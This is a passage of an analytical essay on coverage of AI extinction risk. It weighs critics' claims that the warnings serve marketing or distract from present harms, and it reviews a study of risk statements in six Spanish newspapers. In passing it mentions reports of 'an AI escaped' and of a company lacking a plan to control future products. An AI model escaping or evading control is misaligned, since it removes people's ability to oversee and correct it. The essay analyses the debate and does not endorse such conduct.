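He argues that describing models in human terms helps market them by making them look more advanced and autonomous to investors and customers. The timing makes this plausible, since Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own offering. Critics cited by Axios also say the companies want regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals.

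Coxon doesn't fit the marketing theory well. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still holds equity in OpenAI. Hubinger still works for Anthropic, but saying publicly that the company has no plan for controlling its future products is an unlikely way to attract investors. People with less financial interest in promoting AI provide better evidence. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks, and AI Impacts surveys researchers well beyond the leading companies. If marketing explained the high estimates, those people should give much lower ones, and many do not.

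Agencia SINC's *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades*, apparently a report on the same briefing, also focuses mainly on the charge of distraction, describing extinction talk as a smokescreen for real and immediate problems. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, answered this objection in 2023. MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* quotes him listing bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the urgent risks and saying that societies "can manage multiple risks at once".

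Warnings about extinction can distract from present harms, but recent American experience favours Hendrycks. Lichtenberg cites polls in which at least 71 percent of people opposed a data centre in their area, and he thinks this anger helped Coxon find an audience. If he is right, concern about a present harm drew attention to extinction rather than being displaced by it, though Spain may be different.

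The sceptics have a strong point about responsibility. Saying that "an AI escaped" leaves out the company that built it and was running the test. SINC reports that the experts want the summer's hacks to be called cybercrimes and developers to be legally liable for them. But the people who issued the warnings also blame the companies. Marks says developers carry on because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals, and Coxon wrote that neither of his former employers was acting responsibly. Barro said that the companies, rather than AI, are getting out of hand. Legal liability would make sense to both sides, whatever the chance of extinction.

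### Six Spanish newspapers, 2022 to 2023

Spanish researchers had raised the same suspicion about motives after studying earlier coverage. In *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026) collected 2,705 texts containing the acronym "IA" (AI) that the newspapers El País, El Mundo, 20 Minutos, Infolibre, El Confidencial and elDiario.es published between December 2022 and November 2023. They searched the texts for "riesgo" (risk), discarded irrelevant passages by hand and kept 547 statements that made clear who or what was in danger. They then sorted these by what was at risk and who was speaking.

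Risks to civilisation and humanity were the most common, with 152 statements (27.7 percent), followed by risks to individuals with 145. The economy had 98 and the environment only five. Nearly three quarters of the statements were about something other than the fate of humanity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction displaced every other concern. The sceptics' complaint looks better founded for environmental harm, although a search for "riesgo" would miss articles that discuss electricity or water use without using the word.

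The media themselves, regulators and companies did most of the talking, and civil society had little say. As for who amplified the risks, García-Orosa and colleagues suspect that some technology company representatives promoted long-term existential dangers out of self-interest, drawing attention away from immediate harms and hindering regulation. They also found voices that played the risks down and tried to discredit those who warned of them, but their abstract does not say which groups these came from. Counting statements can show who spoke and about what. It cannot show why, and the claim about regulation sits awkwardly with Altman's appearance before the US Senate in May 2023, when he acknowledged the importance of regulating AI. (He may, of course, have hoped for weak rules.)

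El País accounts for 255 of the texts and 76 of the statements, or about three statements for every ten texts, compared with two for every ten across all six newspapers. Its monthly total rose from 23 texts in April 2023 to 38 in May, the month Hinton's departure from Google became news. The extinction statement appeared on 30 May, too late to explain much of that rise.

The comparison between newspapers needs some caution because the published table contains an error. For El Confidencial, it lists 111 passages with the word "risk" but 282 in which the word refers to AI. The tables also count texts by newspaper, not by reporter, so they cannot show whether Criado wrote any of the 255.
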